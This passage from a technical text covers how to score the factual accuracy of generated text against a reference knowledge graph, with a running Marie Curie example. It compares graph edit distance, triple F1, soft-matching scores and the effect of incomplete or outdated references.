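An open-ended biography has no single correct answer to guide the selection. One option is to check which facts usually appear for similar subjects, as the Wikidata tool Recoin does to find gaps in entries. In Wikidata, 97% of entries for capital cities include coordinates and 82% include a population figure. An evaluator could count an omission only when the missing fact is of a common type. But Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that the most common facts about people are generic ones, such as birth dates, while discoveries and awards are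 less common. The evaluator might then penalize a biography for omitting Curie's birth date but not for omitting her discovery of polonium.

### True statements missing from the reference

Suppose a biography makes 20 statements, all true, and the reference contains 15 of them and nothing else. Precision is 15/20, or 0.75, so the biography appears to have an error rate of 25%. Recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.86. If every edit counts as 1, the edit distance is at least 5, because the program must delete five edges. It rises to 10 if each of those edges leads to a different entity that the reference lacks.

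If the method allows an "unknown" verdict, 15 statements are supported, five are unknown and none are contradicted. The table compares this biography with two others. The reference for the last one also contains the five facts that the biography gets wrong.

| Biography | Errors if missing means false | Errors among checked statements | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true statements | 5 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 0 + 5 |
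| 15 true, 5 false but outside the reference | 5 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 0 + 5 |
| 15 true, 5 that contradict the reference | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 |

In the last column, "0 + 5" means none of the 15 matched statements is unknown and all five of the others are. The first two biographies get identical results under either method, although one contains five false statements. An "unknown" verdict avoids counting true statements as errors, but it also misses false statements that can't be checked against the reference. An evaluator who uses it should report the number of unknowns alongside the error rate, since a text could otherwise score well by making claims that are hard to check.

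Suppose a share *t* of a text's statements is true and the reference contains a share *c* of those true statements. If the metric counts every statement missing from the reference as false, the measured precision is *t* × *c*. A text that is 90% accurate would score 0.675 against a reference that covers 75% of its true statements.

Coverage can be much lower than 75%. Razniewski and colleagues describe a comparison of DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, with statements that a program extracted from English Wikipedia. DBpedia fully contained 18% of the statements, partly contained 23% and lacked the other 59%. Its vocabulary could not express 42% of the statements, even in part.

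Wikidata also lacks many of the entities that language models mention. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a knowledge base of 1.6 million entities by questioning GPT-5.1. Wikidata lacked 36.8% of a random sample of 1,000 of these entities. Web sources confirmed that 90.5% of the missing entities were real, so about a third of the sample was real but absent from Wikidata. Most of the missing entities were obscure, and 62.5% appeared only once in the new knowledge base. The problem should therefore be smaller for texts about famous people.

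The gaps are also uneven. Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, note that many Wikidata entries have few properties and that most editors work only on subjects that interest them. Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, scored entries for oil paintings on features such as detail, references and links to other entries. They classified 48% of the entries for Brazilian paintings as thin "stubs", but none of the entries for French ones. Equally accurate texts about the two countries' paintings could therefore receive different error rates.

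### When to return "unknown"

Razniewski and colleagues describe several ways to interpret a fact that is missing from a knowledge base. It counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. If the knowledge base lists Curie only as a Polish citizen, a closed-world program rejects the claim that she was Australian, while an open-world program returns "unknown". An open-world program therefore can't reject a claim just because the reference lacks it.

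The partial completeness assumption is a compromise. If the reference lists at least one value for a relation, the program treats the list as complete. If it lists none, the answer is unknown. This can fail for relations with several values, such as awards. In the survey's example, the knowledge base lists two of Curie's awards, including the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the program would reject the true statement that she also won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

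Wikidata editors can enter "none" to show that a property has no value, or "some" to show that a value exists but is unknown (Schmelzeisen et al., 2021, *Wikidated 1.0*). If an entry gives "none" for a person's children, a text that names a daughter contradicts it.

FAITH returns "unverifiable" when it can't find a claim's entities in UMLS, and leaves the claim out of the score. Unverifiable claims can be common. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked two AI-written encyclopedias against Wikipedia and found that 13.3% of claims in one and 19.1% in the other were unverifiable.

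A fact can fail to match even when the reference contains it. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of facts extracted by an LLM against Wikidata. When the program linked the entities correctly, over 95% of the facts matched. Most failures occurred because the program chose the wrong entry among many with similar names. Wikidata also had too few "influenced by" relations to check that kind of claim automatically.

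### Facts that change

A reference can also become outdated. The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that Wikidata still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of the streaming company Roku, which had moved to San Jose in 2019. Scoring a text against that entry would count San Jose as an error and Los Gatos as correct.

Updating the reference can change a score even when nothing in the world has changed. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, examined 200 changes to Wikidata entries for Premier League footballers in 2020. Only 9% reflected a real event, such as a player joining a new team. Another 62% added facts that were already true, and 29% were corrections. The sample covers four properties of one group of people, but it shows why an evaluator should use the same copy of the reference for every text in a comparison.

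Wikidata records that Albert Einstein's German citizenship ended in 1933. If a program reduces this to (Albert Einstein, citizen of, Germany), it will accept a text that calls him a German citizen in 1940. To catch the error, the reference graph and the graph extracted from the text both need to keep the dates.

Some facts need less attention because they rarely change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found that properties with a single value, such as birthplace, tend to be stable, as do facts about people who have died. They trained a model that predicts whether a property will change within three years, with an F1 score of up to 0.83. An evaluator could use such predictions to mark a mismatch as "unknown" when the reference is old and the fact is likely to have changed.

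## Graph edit distance step by step

Edit distance expresses the difference between a generated graph and a reference graph as a number. In the Curie example, the wrong birthplace can add 1, 2 or 4 to that number, depending on which edits the evaluator allows.

### Edit operations and edit paths

The six edit operations are inserting, deleting or relabelling either a node or an edge. Much of the literature calls relabelling "substitution".

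Blumenthal, Boria and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing heuristics for graph edit distance computation*, allow a program to insert or delete a node only when no edge touches it. Zeng, Tung and colleagues explain why in *Comparing Stars*. Deleting Paris first would leave the "born in" edge without one of its endpoints. If deleting a node also removed its edges without counting them, deleting a node with fifty edges would add no more to the distance than deleting a node with one. Removing Paris from the Curie graph therefore takes two operations, deleting the edge and then deleting the node.

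An edit path is a sequence of operations that turns one graph into the other. Each operation *e* has a cost *c*(*e*) of zero or more, and the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its operations. For a generated graph G and a reference graph H, the graph edit distance is the cost of the cheapest path:

GED(G, H) = min [*c*(*e*₁) + *c*(*e*₂) + … + *c*(*e*ₖ)]

The minimum is over all edit paths *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ from G to H.

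Any two graphs have many edit paths between them. If every operation costs 1, a program could delete all four nodes and three edges of the generated Curie graph and then build the reference from nothing, at a total cost of 14. It could also relabel Paris as Warsaw, at a cost of 1. The graphs differ, so no path can cost 0, and the distance is 1.

Blumenthal and colleagues point out that this definition is intuitive but of little use to a program, because even recognising a valid path in a reasonable time is difficult. Algorithms instead use an equivalent definition based on node maps. A node map pairs each node of the generated graph with a node of the reference graph or marks it for deletion, and the program inserts any reference nodes left over. The node map also determines the edge edits. If an edge's two ends map to nodes that the reference also connects, the program keeps the edge, relabelling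 it if necessary. Otherwise it deletes the edge. It then inserts any reference edges that are still missing.

### Three costs for one wrong birthplace

The table shows the Curie example under three conventions, with a cost of 1 for each edit that counts.

| Convention | Cheapest edits | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Entities and relations can be relabelled | Relabel Paris as Warsaw | 1 |
| Entities can't be relabelled | Delete the edge to Paris, delete Paris, insert Warsaw, insert the edge to Warsaw | 4 |
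| Only edges count, with no relabelling | Delete the edge to Paris, insert the edge to Warsaw | 2 |

Relabelling makes sense when a label describes a property of a node, such as the position of a point in a handwritten letter. In a knowledge graph, a node's label usually identifies the entity it represents. Changing "Paris" to "Warsaw" replaces one city with another and changes every triple that contains that node.

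This can make a very inaccurate text look almost correct. Suppose a text says that Lise Meitner was born in Warsaw, married Pierre Curie and won the Nobel Prize in Physics. All three statements are false, but relabelling the Lise Meitner node as Marie Curie corrects all three, so the first convention still gives a distance of 1. The second gives 8, because the program has to replace one node and three edges. The third gives 6.

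With relabelling, the amount an error adds to the distance can also depend on unrelated facts. Pierre Curie was born in Paris. If both the text and the reference include that fact, relabelling Paris as Warsaw would make Pierre's birthplace wrong. The shortest edit path is now to insert Warsaw, delete the edge from Marie to Paris and insert an edge from Marie to Warsaw. The same mistake about Marie's birthplace therefore adds 3 to the distance instead of 1. If only edges count, it adds 2 in both cases.

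### Normalised edit distance

A distance of 2 is a large difference between graphs with two triples each and a small one between graphs with a hundred. To compare texts of different lengths, an evaluator can normalise the distance as Sbodio and colleagues did, dividing it by the maximum cost, which is that of deleting one graph and building the other. Writing ∅ for a graph with no nodes or edges, the formula is:

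NGED(G, H) = GED(G, H) / [GED(G, ∅) + GED(∅, H)]

Each Curie graph has four nodes and three edges, so the maximum is 7 + 7 = 14 under the first two conventions. If only edges count, it is 3 + 3 = 6. The normalised distances are:

- 1/14, or about 0.07, if entities can be relabelled
- 4/14, or about 0.29, if they can't
- 2/6, or about 0.33, if only edges count.

The edge-only convention gives the highest normalised distance, although its unnormalised distance is lower than the second convention's. A threshold of 0.1 would accept the text under the first convention and reject it under the other two, so an evaluator who reports a threshold also needs to report the edit costs.

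The normalised distance is 1 when exactly one of the graphs is empty. If the generated graph is empty, the program has to insert the whole reference graph. If the reference graph is empty, the program has to delete the whole generated graph. Sbodio and colleagues interpret the first case as a failure to extract anything and the second as a graph made up entirely of hallucinations.

In text evaluation, an empty generated graph may also come from a text that makes no factual claims. If a language model answers "I don't know", for example, its graph is empty even if the extractor works perfectly, and the score of 1 reflects only omissions. If both graphs are empty, the formula gives 0/0, so the evaluator has to define the score separately. Zero is the natural choice because the graphs are identical.

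With relabelling, an unrelated text can score better than an empty one. Suppose that, instead of describing Curie, a model writes that Mozart left Salzburg, admired Haydn and composed *Don Giovanni*. Its graph, like the reference graph, has one subject with edges to three other nodes. Turning it into the Curie reference takes 7 edits, relabelling all four nodes and all three edges, so the normalised distance is 7/14, or 0.5. Ranking answers by this score would place the text about Mozart above "I don't know". Under the other two conventions, both answers score 1.

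Not all papers divide the distance by the same quantity. Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026) divide by the average number of nodes in the two graphs when comparing graphs of a language model's reasoning. Their system, GRAPHEVAL, is unrelated to the GraphEval of Sansford and colleagues. In the Curie example, their method would turn a distance of 1 into 0.25 instead of 0.07, so normalised distances from different papers may not be comparable.

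### Why the edge-only distance is the same as F1

Under the edge-only convention, normalised edit distance gives the same information as triple F1 if each entity has a unique identity. A generated triple then matches a reference triple only when both have the same subject, relation and object.

Let *g* be the number of triples in the generated graph, *h* the number in the reference graph and *s* the number they share. Without relabelling, the program has to delete the *g* − *s* generated triples that the reference lacks and insert the *h* − *s* reference triples that the text lacks. The distance is therefore:

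(*g* − *s*) + (*h* − *s*) = *g* + *h* − 2*s*

Deleting the whole generated graph costs *g*, and building the whole reference costs *h*. The normalised distance is:

(*g* + *h* − 2*s*) / (*g* + *h*) = 1 − 2*s*/(*g* + *h*)

Precision is *s*/*g* and recall is *s*/*h*. Their harmonic mean is:

F1 = 2(*s*/*g*)(*s*/*h*) / (*s*/*g* + *s*/*h*) = 2*s*/(*g* + *h*)

So the normalised distance is 1 − F1. If the graphs share no triples, F1 counts as 0 and the distance is 1. In the Curie example, *g* and *h* are both 3 and *s* is 2, which gives an F1 of 4/6 and a normalised distance of 2/6.

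He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, use a score of this kind to test language models on computer science tasks. The nodes in their graph task are fixed, so only the edges can be wrong. They count the edges that appear in only one of the two graphs, divide by the two graphs' combined number of edges, and subtract the result from 1. They call this an edit distance score, but by the algebra above it is the F1 of the edges. On a task with graphs of points in space, the models recovered much of each graph without getting a whole one right, with an average edit distance score of 0.67 and an average share of exactly correct answers of 0.00.

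Bunke (1997), in *On a Relation Between Graph Edit Distance and Maximum Common Subgraph*, studied a more general connection between edit distance and overlap. A maximum common subgraph is the largest graph that two graphs both contain. When entities have unique identities and only edges count, it consists of the *s* shared triples, so it is easy to find.

For a single text, edge-only distance equals 1 minus F1, so reporting both adds no information. The same is true of averages over many texts if F1 is calculated for each text and then averaged. Pooling all the triples before calculating F1 gives long texts more weight, so the result can differ from 1 minus the average distance.

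### What relabelling adds

F1 doesn't distinguish a contradiction from an omission and an unrelated addition. Suppose two texts both give Marie Curie's birthplace and Nobel Prize correctly. The first says that she divorced Pierre Curie. The second leaves out their marriage but adds that she directed a laboratory. Each text has two of the three reference triples and one triple that isn't in the reference, so both have an F1 of 2/3.

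Edit distance can separate them if the program may relabel relations but not entities. Dickinson, Bunke and colleagues (2004), in *Matching graphs with unique node labels*, use this convention, with an infinite cost for relabelling a node and a cost of 1 for everything else. They show that the distance is the sum of three counts:

- the nodes that appear in only one graph
- the connections between nodes that appear in only one graph
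- the connections that appear in both graphs with different labels.

For the text about divorce, only the last count is above zero, and the distance is 1. This edit changes "divorced" to "married", which is also the correction the text needs. For the text about the laboratory, the program has to delete one node and one edge and insert one of each, so the distance is 4. The distance is also 4 for the original Curie text, which has Paris in place of Warsaw.

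The formula allows at most one edge in each direction between two nodes. Knowledge graphs often have more, as when Marie Curie both married Pierre and worked with him. A program then has to compare the set of relations between the two people in each graph and determine which relations to pair.

If the program may also relabel entities, it can pair unrelated facts. In the laboratory example, it would relabel the laboratory as Pierre Curie and "directed" as "married", at a cost of 2. That cost is lower than the cost of deleting one fact and inserting the other, but the two facts don't conflict. The lowest-cost edit path therefore can't establish that a text contradicts its reference.

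An evaluator can prevent some of these pairings by assigning a large penalty to relabeling a person as an institution. A stricter rule would allow an entity to be replaced only when the rest of the triple is the same. This would leave the laboratory and the marriage unpaired but still produce false contradictions for relations that can have several values, such as children.

### Why the general problem is hard

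When any node may become any other, the number of possible node maps grows very quickly with graph size. Two graphs with four nodes each have 209 node maps, including those that delete some or all of the nodes. With ten nodes each, there are about 235 million, and with 16 there are about six quadrillion. *Fast Computation of Graph Edit Distance* (2017) attributes the difficulty to this tolerance of errors, since nodes can match even if they have different labels and different numbers of edges.

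Some algorithms can skip most of these maps, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the graphs' size. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Zeng and colleagues prove this by showing that a program that calculates edit distance could also decide whether a large graph contains a copy of a smaller one, a problem known to be hard. Suppose every operation costs 1, the small graph has 5 nodes and 6 edges, and the large one has 8 nodes and 10 edges. Turning the small graph into the large one takes at least 3 node insertions and 4 edge insertions, so the distance is at least 7. It is exactly 7 if the large graph contains the small one, because the program then only has to add the missing parts. If it doesn't, the program also has to change part of the small graph, and the distance is higher. A fast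 way to calculate edit distance would therefore give a fast way to check for containment.

Approximating the distance with a guaranteed error bound is also difficult. Suppose an algorithm guaranteed a result no more than ten times the true distance. For two graphs that differ only in the order of their nodes, the true distance is 0, so the algorithm would have to return 0. As Blumenthal and colleagues note, any algorithm with such a guarantee must therefore recognise when two graphs have the same structure, and no one knows a polynomial-time method for doing that in general.

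In 2009, Zeng and colleagues wrote that the most widely used exact method was practical for graphs of up to about 12 nodes. Ten years later, Blumenthal and colleagues reported that no available exact algorithm could reliably handle more than 16. The graph of a biography that links its subject to 20 different people, places and dates has 21 nodes, which is more than either limit.

### Why unique names make it easy

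The difficulty largely disappears if each entity has a unique name and the program may not relabel entities. The Marie Curie node in the generated graph can then match only the Marie Curie node in the reference graph. If the reference graph has no such node, the program deletes the one in the generated graph. This leaves only one node map to consider, so the program only has to count the edits.

Dickinson and colleagues show that when each node has a unique label, the time needed grows with the square of the number of nodes, since a graph with *n* nodes can have about *n*² connections. They developed the method partly to detect unusual events in computer networks, where each machine has its own identifier, and report that it can handle graphs with thousands of nodes. Knowledge graphs usually have far fewer connections than the maximum, so comparing two lists of triples is even faster.

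For generated text, names must be consistent across both graphs as well as unique within each. If a node is named "Madame Curie" in the text's graph and "Marie Curie" in the reference graph, the program deletes one node and inserts the other, along with all their edges. Entity linking prevents this. Another option is to accept names with similar meanings, but then a node may again have several possible matches.

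### Exact search

Exact algorithms avoid examining every node map by abandoning those that can't lead to the best answer. *Graph edit distance* (2015) describes one family based on A*, a general method for finding the lowest-cost path through a set of choices. The program decides what to do with one node at a time. For each partial map, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, then continues with the map with the lowest total.

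In the Curie example, with relabelling allowed, the program might match Marie, Pierre and the prize with themselves at a cost of 0. If it then relabels Paris as Warsaw, the map is complete at a cost of 1. If it deletes Paris instead, it also has to delete an edge and insert Warsaw with a new edge, for a total cost of 4. Once it has found the complete map with a cost of 1, it can ignore any partial map whose cost is already at least 1, such as one that relabels Marie as Pierre.

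The estimate must never be higher than the true remaining cost, or the program could throw away the best path. A very low estimate is safe but rules out few maps. An exact estimate would rule out the most, but would take exponential time to calculate.

Another family of exact methods uses binary linear programming. Each possible match between two nodes or two edges becomes a variable that is 1 if the match is used and 0 if it isn't. An existing general-purpose solver then searches for the set of mutually consistent matches with the lowest total edit cost. The problem is still NP-hard.

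Making the graphs smaller also helps because it leaves fewer nodes to match. Sbodio and colleagues started with graphs in RDF, a standard format for triples in which every number or piece of text has its own node. They turned each of these values into a property of the node it described, so that a measurement and its value became one node. Inserting or deleting a node then added more to the distance if the node had more properties, so the values still counted in the comparison.

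### Approximation by linear assignment

For larger graphs, researchers often use a method by Riesen and Bunke, which *Computing Optimal Assignments in Linear Time for Approximate Graph Matching* (2019) summarises. The method treats node matching as an assignment problem. The program fills in a table with the cost of matching each generated node to each reference node, finds the set of one-to-one matches with the lowest total cost, and works out the edge edits that follow from those matches.

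Suppose a text says that Marie Curie was born in Paris and died in London, while the reference says she was born in Warsaw and died in Passy, in the French Alps. If the table counts only node relabelling, each of the four possible matches between a wrong place and a right one counts as one edit. The program might then pair Paris with Passy and London with Warsaw. It would also have to swap the labels "born in" and "died in", which makes the distance 4 instead of the correct 2.

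Riesen and Bunke's method avoids this by adding the cost of matching the edges around each node:

| | Warsaw (born in) | Passy (died in) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (born in) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| London (died in) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The optimal assignment now pairs Paris with Warsaw and London with Passy. *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations* (2023) notes that the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, finds the optimal assignment in cubic time. Doubling the number of nodes therefore makes the calculation about eight times longer, which is far more manageable than exponential growth.

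*An interdisciplinary survey of network similarity methods* (2019) warns that the result can be wrong even when the program solves the assignment problem perfectly. Each cell of the table accounts for a node's own edges, but not for the nodes at the other ends of those edges. Suppose a text swaps the Curies' birthplaces, so that Marie was born in Paris and Pierre in Warsaw. Both graphs contain the same two people and the same two cities, and each person has one "born in" edge. Matching every node with itself therefore appears to require no edits.

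Both edges lead to the wrong city, so when the program computes the edge edits, it deletes both and inserts two others, for a total of 4 edits. The exact distance is 2, because swapping the two city labels takes two edits and also corrects the errors.

The cost of the resulting edit path is an upper bound on the graph edit distance. As Blumenthal and colleagues explain, every node map gives a valid edit path, and the distance is the lowest cost of any valid path. The total from the assignment table can be lower than the distance, as in the swapped-birthplace example, where it was 0. Some methods also calculate a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact distance without an exhaustive search.

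*A Quadratic Assignment Formulation of the Graph Edit Distance* (2015) describes the paths found by assignment as usually short but not minimal. Such paths are often good enough for finding similar graphs in a large collection. They are more of a problem for ranking two texts with similar scores, since the approximation may overestimate one distance more than the other.

Revalor and colleagues simplify the calculation further by matching the nodes in one assignment problem and the edges in another, without requiring matched edges to connect matched nodes. They sample several chains of reasoning for each question and compare every pair, so five chains require ten comparisons. The looser matching suits their purpose because two chains can express the same reasoning in slightly different ways. A fact checker that matched edges only by relation would miss the swapped birthplaces, since both graphs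 contain two "born in" edges.

### Default costs in NetworkX

Many evaluators use an existing algorithm. Sbodio and colleagues used *graph_edit_distance*, a function in NetworkX, a widely used Python graph library. Its documentation gives a default cost of 1 for inserting or deleting a node or an edge, and 0 for relabelling one. Unless the user supplies a matching rule or a relabelling cost, the function ignores labels and compares only the graphs' shape.

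With these defaults, the Curie text gets a distance of 0. Its graph and the reference both have one node with edges to three others, so the program treats them as identical. The texts about Lise Meitner and Mozart also get 0. An evaluator who used the defaults to check facts would conclude that all three texts match the reference.

The user has to supply a function, *node_match*, that decides whether two nodes count as equal when comparing entities. A similar function, *edge_match*, compares relations. The Curie distance is 1 when both functions are used, but a text that says Marie divorced Pierre still has a distance of 0 if only *node_match* is supplied.

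The matching functions receive a node's attributes but not its identifier. If a user creates a node with the identifier "Paris" and no attributes, *node_match* has no name to compare, so the user also has to store the name as an attribute. The graphs need to be directed, or the program will treat (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, born in, Marie Curie) as the same fact.

A user who wants to forbid the relabelling of entities can set a high cost for it. In the Curie example, the program would still relabel Paris at any cost below 4, because the alternative is to delete and insert both a node and an edge, which takes four operations at a cost of 1 each. Dickinson and colleagues avoid this problem by making the cost infinite. For the edge-only distance, a program can compare the two sets of triples without a graph library.

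NetworkX also lets the user set a time limit. When the time runs out, the function returns the best distance found so far, which may be higher than the true one. A separate function, *optimize_graph_edit_distance*, returns a series of improving approximations. An evaluator who uses either option should record which comparisons finished, because comparisons of large graphs are more likely to run out of time and overestimate the distance.

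### Charging more for false additions

So far, insertions and deletions have had the same cost. An evaluator may want to change this, because a false statement in a medical leaflet is usually worse than a missing detail. Turning the generated graph into the reference graph requires deleting unsupported triples and inserting omitted ones, so a higher deletion cost penalizes unsupported triples more than omissions.

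In this example, only edges count. Deleting one adds 3 to the raw distance, and inserting one adds 1. The table compares two texts with the three-fact Curie reference by normalised distance.

| Text | Equal costs | Deletion 3, insertion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts and one unsupported addition | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Two of the three facts, with no additions | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

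The text with the omission scores worse when the edit costs are equal, but the text with the addition scores worse when they are unequal. So the evaluator's choice of costs can reverse the ranking of two texts even if the graphs stay the same.

Unequal costs also have an exact counterpart among matching scores. If a deletion costs *a* and an insertion costs *b*, the normalised edge-only distance is:

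[*a*(*g* − *s*) + *b*(*h* − *s*)] / (*ag* + *bh*) = 1 − (*a* + *b*)*s*/(*ag* + *bh*)

This equals 1 minus F-beta, a version of F1 that can weight precision and recall differently, with β² = *b*/*a*. In the table, β² is 1/3, so precision has more weight than recall. If insertions count for 0, the distance is 1 minus precision, and omissions no longer affect it. If deletions count for 0, the distance is 1 minus recall.

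Relabelling also needs a suitable cost. Suppose deletions cost 3 and insertions cost 1, but relabelling a node still costs 1. Replacing Warsaw with Paris would then cost a third as much as adding one unsupported relation between people already in the graph. That would be strange, because the wrong birthplace is both a false statement and a missing true one. A relabelling cost of 4 would equal the cost of one edge deletion plus one edge insertion.

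Costs can also depend on the labels. Blumenthal and colleagues give an example from letter recognition in which each node is a point on the page, and the cost of relabelling a node is 0.75 times the distance between the old point and the new one. An evaluator could treat dates similarly and assign a lower cost to a marriage dated one year too early than to one dated fifty years too early.

Unequal insertion and deletion costs make the distance asymmetric. If the text contains one unsupported triple, turning the text into the reference costs 3 because that triple must be deleted, while turning the reference into the text costs 1 because it must be inserted. A metric must be symmetric, and Blumenthal and colleagues note that edit distance inherits its metric properties from the edit costs.

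This asymmetry is harmless when an evaluator always compares a text with its reference, since the two graphs have different roles. It matters when comparing two generated texts, because neither is the natural starting point. The order of the graphs also matters in software. NetworkX turns the first graph into the second, so the generated graph has to come first. If the user reverses them, the program will count each omission as 3 and each unsupported addition as 1, the opposite of what the evaluator intended.

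## Matching scores used instead of edit distance

Most systems that detect factual errors score how well the generated graph matches the reference graph instead of counting the edits between them. Ideally, the score should penalise differences in fact but not in wording.

Two versions of the Curie example show how this affects each score. In the first, the text's graph has (Marie Curie, birth year, 1867) and the reference has (Marie Curie, date of birth, 1867). In the second, the text gives Curie's birthplace as Paris instead of Warsaw. Each graph also contains the marriage and the Nobel Prize, which match exactly. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

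| Score | What it compares | "Birth year" for "date of birth" | Paris for Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple F1 | Whole triples, which must be identical | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| G-BERTScore | Triples, by similarity of meaning | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Entity grounding | Entities only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Relation preservation | Triples, allowing compatible relation names | 1 or 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | The surroundings of each entity | 1 | 0.21 |
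| Smatch | Names and relations, after aligning the graphs | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Entailment | Each triple with the source text | 1 | 0.67 |

The kernel scores are calculated without relation names, assuming five rounds of relabelling. The entailment scores are the share of triples that the source supports, assuming the classifier makes no mistakes.

### Exact matching

Triple F1 is 2*s*/(*g* + *h*), where *g* is the number of generated triples, *h* is the number of reference triples, and *s* is the number they share. It is 0.67 for both Curie texts. Whole-graph F1 is stricter because a graph counts as a match only if all its nodes and edges match, so both texts score 0.

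*PiVe* (Han, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for improving the graphs that LLMs extract. One of its examples is a text about the swimmer Francisco Uranga, born in 1905. GPT-3.5 first extracted (Francisco Uranga, birth year, 1905), while the reference had (Francisco Uranga, date of birth, 01 January 1905). On a later attempt, the model changed the relation to "date of birth", but the triples still didn't match because the dates differed. The text gives only the year, so an accurate extractor could not have produced the reference triple.

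### Soft matching with G-BERTScore

*ExplaGraphs* (2021) introduced G-BERTScore for graphs that explain arguments, where people can word the same idea in many ways. It treats each triple as a sentence and uses BERTScore to compare every generated triple with every reference triple. BERTScore represents each word as an embedding that depends on its context, matches it to the most similar word in the other sentence, and combines the similarities into an F1 score.

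The program then chooses the one-to-one pairing of triples with the highest total similarity, *S*. Precision is *S*/*g*, recall is *S*/*h*, and their harmonic mean is:

G-BERTScore = 2*S*/(*g* + *h*)

This is the formula for triple F1 with *S* in place of *s*, so a near match adds a fraction instead of 0.

Suppose BERTScore gives 0.90 for the two birth-date triples and 0.95 for the two birthplace triples. The text with the harmless difference in wording scores (1 + 1 + 0.90)/3, or about 0.97, and the text with the wrong birthplace scores about 0.98. These similarities are invented, but the order is plausible because the birthplace triples differ by one word, and both words are European capitals.

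A good graph can score well below the maximum if the reference expresses the same argument differently. In ExplaGraphs, human-written graphs scored in place of a model's output averaged 71.1 out of 100 on G-BERTScore, although people judged 80.3% of them correct.

Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026), in *FactSim*, use a similar score for summaries of product reviews, but without one-to-one pairing. They calculate two averages:

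- coverage, the average similarity between each fact in the reviews and the closest fact in the summary
- consistency, the average similarity between each fact in the summary and the closest fact in the reviews.

FactSim is the harmonic mean of the two. If ten reviews mention that a shoe is comfortable, that fact counts ten times towards coverage, which suits a summary of opinions. In a biography, the lack of one-to-one pairing can hide an error. If a text says that Curie was born in Warsaw and also in Paris, both triples can match the single Warsaw triple in the reference. G-BERTScore would have to pair the Paris triple with something else or leave it unmatched.

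*Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) counts the character changes between every two triples and uses the counts to find the best overall pairing. Llama 3.1 70B then decides whether the triples in each pair mean the same thing. The LLM can accept "birth year" and reject Paris, but it judges only the pairs it is given. If a correct triple is worded very differently from its counterpart, the method may pair it with the wrong triple.

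### Similarity thresholds

An evaluator can also count two triples as a match whenever their similarity exceeds a threshold. With the invented similarities above, the results would be:

| Threshold | "Birth year" for "date of birth" (0.90) | Paris for Warsaw (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.92 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 0.97 | Rejected | Rejected |

No threshold both accepts the paraphrase and rejects the wrong city. A lower threshold accepts more paraphrases but also more swapped names, because names of the same kind appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings.

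In *HalluGraph*, Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025) tested this on legal questions. They created false answers by changing names (for example, replacing "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc.") and by adding logical contradictions. BERTScore distinguished the false answers from the true ones only slightly better than chance.

Negation causes a similar problem. Anghinoni and Sanchez found that BERTScore rated "The car is not good, it is not fast at all" as closer to "The car is good, it is very fast" than to "The car is bad, it is slow". Their extractor avoids this by using an LLM to reduce each description to one word, so "not fast at all" becomes "slow". This doesn't help distinguish Paris from Warsaw, because both are already single words.

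Ghanem and Cruz count a whole graph as correct if its G-BERTScore is above 0.95. The Curie graph with Paris would pass if the similarity of the two birthplace triples were above 0.85, since (1 + 1 + 0.85)/3 = 0.95.

WebNLG is a collection of texts with matching graphs. Without training on WebNLG or examples in the prompt, the Mistral language model got 2.3% of the graphs exactly right, but 33.3% passed the threshold. After training on WebNLG and with seven examples in the prompt, it got 34.7% exactly right and 57.7% passed. Some of the graphs that passed without being exactly right are valid paraphrases, but the pass rate alone doesn't show how many contain wrong names.

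The best setup also depended on the score. The trained model did better on exact matches with WebNLG examples, but slightly more of its graphs passed the soft threshold with examples from another dataset.

### Entity and relation coverage

Noël and colleagues score entities and relations separately. Entity grounding (EG) is the share of entities in the generated graph that also appear in the reference. Two entities match if they have the same type and the same text, ignoring minor formatting differences.

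Relation preservation (RP) is the share of generated triples that have a counterpart in the reference. The entities at both ends must match, but the relation names only have to be compatible. For example, "birth year" can match "date of birth" if the evaluator treats the two as compatible.

For the text that names Paris, three of the four entities and two of the three triples match, so EG is 0.75 and RP is 0.67. Noël and colleagues combine the two as:

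α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

They typically set α to about 0.7, which gives a combined score of 0.725 here. If the source mentions Paris in another context, EG rises to 1 and the combined score to 0.9, although the text contains the same mistake. Similarly, a contract summary that swaps the tenant and the landlord can have perfect entity grounding. The swap would lower only RP, which has less than a third of the weight.

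Neither measure penalises omissions, because both start from the generated graph. The reference also includes entities and relations extracted from the user's question. If a user asks why Marie Curie's birth in Paris mattered to her career, and the extractor records Paris as her birthplace, an answer that repeats the mistake would match the reference perfectly.

### The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel

The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel compares the surroundings of each node. Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, developed this family of methods for large graphs and tested it on molecules and proteins. The basic version works as follows:

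1. Label each node, in this case with the name of an entity.
2. Combine each node's label with a sorted list of its neighbours' labels.
3. Replace each distinct combination with a new short label, using the same replacements in both graphs.
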